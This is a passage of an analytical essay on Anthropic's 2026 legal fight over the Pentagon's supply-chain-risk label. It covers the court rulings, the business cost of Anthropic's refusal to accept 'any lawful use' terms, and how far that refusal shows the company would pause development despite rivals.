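Lin found in March that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes her calling this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Her final ruling confirmed that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she doubted the official explanation partly because the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling it a supply-chain risk, which made little sense if officials feared sabotage.

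She did not order anyone to buy Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department may reject a supplier's terms and use another company's model. It may not tell military contractors to stop doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The Washington judges saw the risk differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing tasks the military considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Neomi Rao agreed and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the decision as a victory for Trump. The decision let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

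On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

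By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the refusal cost

The contract was small for Anthropic. Even if the whole $200 million had fallen in one year, it would have been about 1.4% of the company's $14 billion run-rate revenue that February. Anthropic probably lost more business than that, since the president had told every agency to stop using it. When the Washington court refused to pause the label in April, it still accepted that Anthropic would likely "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

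Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was ready to finish moving its classified work to other models. Anthropic may find it hard to win that work back even if the full court rules in its favour, because military users will have spent months building their systems around a competitor's model.

The government had also made a much worse threat, that contractors would have to stop all business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and sell cloud services to the military, so Anthropic could have lost the chips it trains on if the threat had been carried out. Lin's orders helped to prevent that. Anthropic could have tried to end the threat by accepting Hegseth's wording, but it went to court instead.

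### How well the comparison holds

The refusal is the best evidence against the critics' inference, mainly because Anthropic could have acted on the argument from rivals and did not. No rule stopped other companies from accepting "any lawful use". OpenAI was willing to work with the Pentagon, and Amodei did not believe OpenAI's deal contained real protections. By the memo's logic, Anthropic could have signed with regret, stayed close to the customer and called itself less objectionable than the alternative.

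A critic can reply that the pressure came from a customer. Losing the Pentagon's business did not by itself slow Anthropic's research, and the company had raised $30 billion in its Series G two weeks before it refused. A pause would directly threaten its place at the frontier. Anthropic has therefore shown that it will give up a customer and risk a fight with the government, but not that it will let a rival overtake it.

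The refusal also won Anthropic support. CCIA, a technology trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, criticised the appeals ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reports that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed a rehearing, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". Some of this support came from self-interest or concern about government power, and doesn't imply agreement with Anthropic's two limits. But it made the refusal easier to sustain. A company that delayed its best model could expect some praise from safety researchers, but also complaints from customers and investors who had been promised the model.

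Most of that support came later, though. When Amodei refused in February, he could guess that many people would admire him for it, but he could not guess that a judge would rule for him or that run-rate revenue would more than triple by May.

The refusal was also an unusually clear decision. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept specific wording by a deadline, and the public could see what the company did. A decision about a dangerous model would more often involve uncertain test results and a series of internal meetings, with no outsider demanding a yes or a no.

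These limits should make the refusal weaker evidence, but not worthless. Suppose an observer thinks that a company that would yield on safety had a 50% chance of refusing Hegseth, and that a company that would not yield had a 75% chance. On these guesses, the refusal would cancel out the memo for someone who found it only mildly worrying, and whose estimate of the chance that Anthropic would yield had risen from 50% to 60%. A critic whose estimate had risen to 75% would lower it only to 67%.

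The Responsible Scaling Policy is evidence to the contrary. In Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic cited competition in dropping its promise to pause development even if competitors did not. But within three days it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, although a competitor was ready to take its place.

The company may have thought that pausing alone would do little good, while keeping Claude out of such uses was worthwhile whatever OpenAI did. That reasoning would be consistent, and similar to the distinction Amodei drew in the memo between shares and data centres. Or Anthropic may be willing to lose a customer to keep a promise, but not to risk its lead. Both explanations fit the Gulf investments, the policy change and the refusal. They would predict different behaviour if Anthropic were ahead of its rivals with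 a model it considered dangerous and a delay would let them catch up. Even the revised policy calls for a delay in that case.
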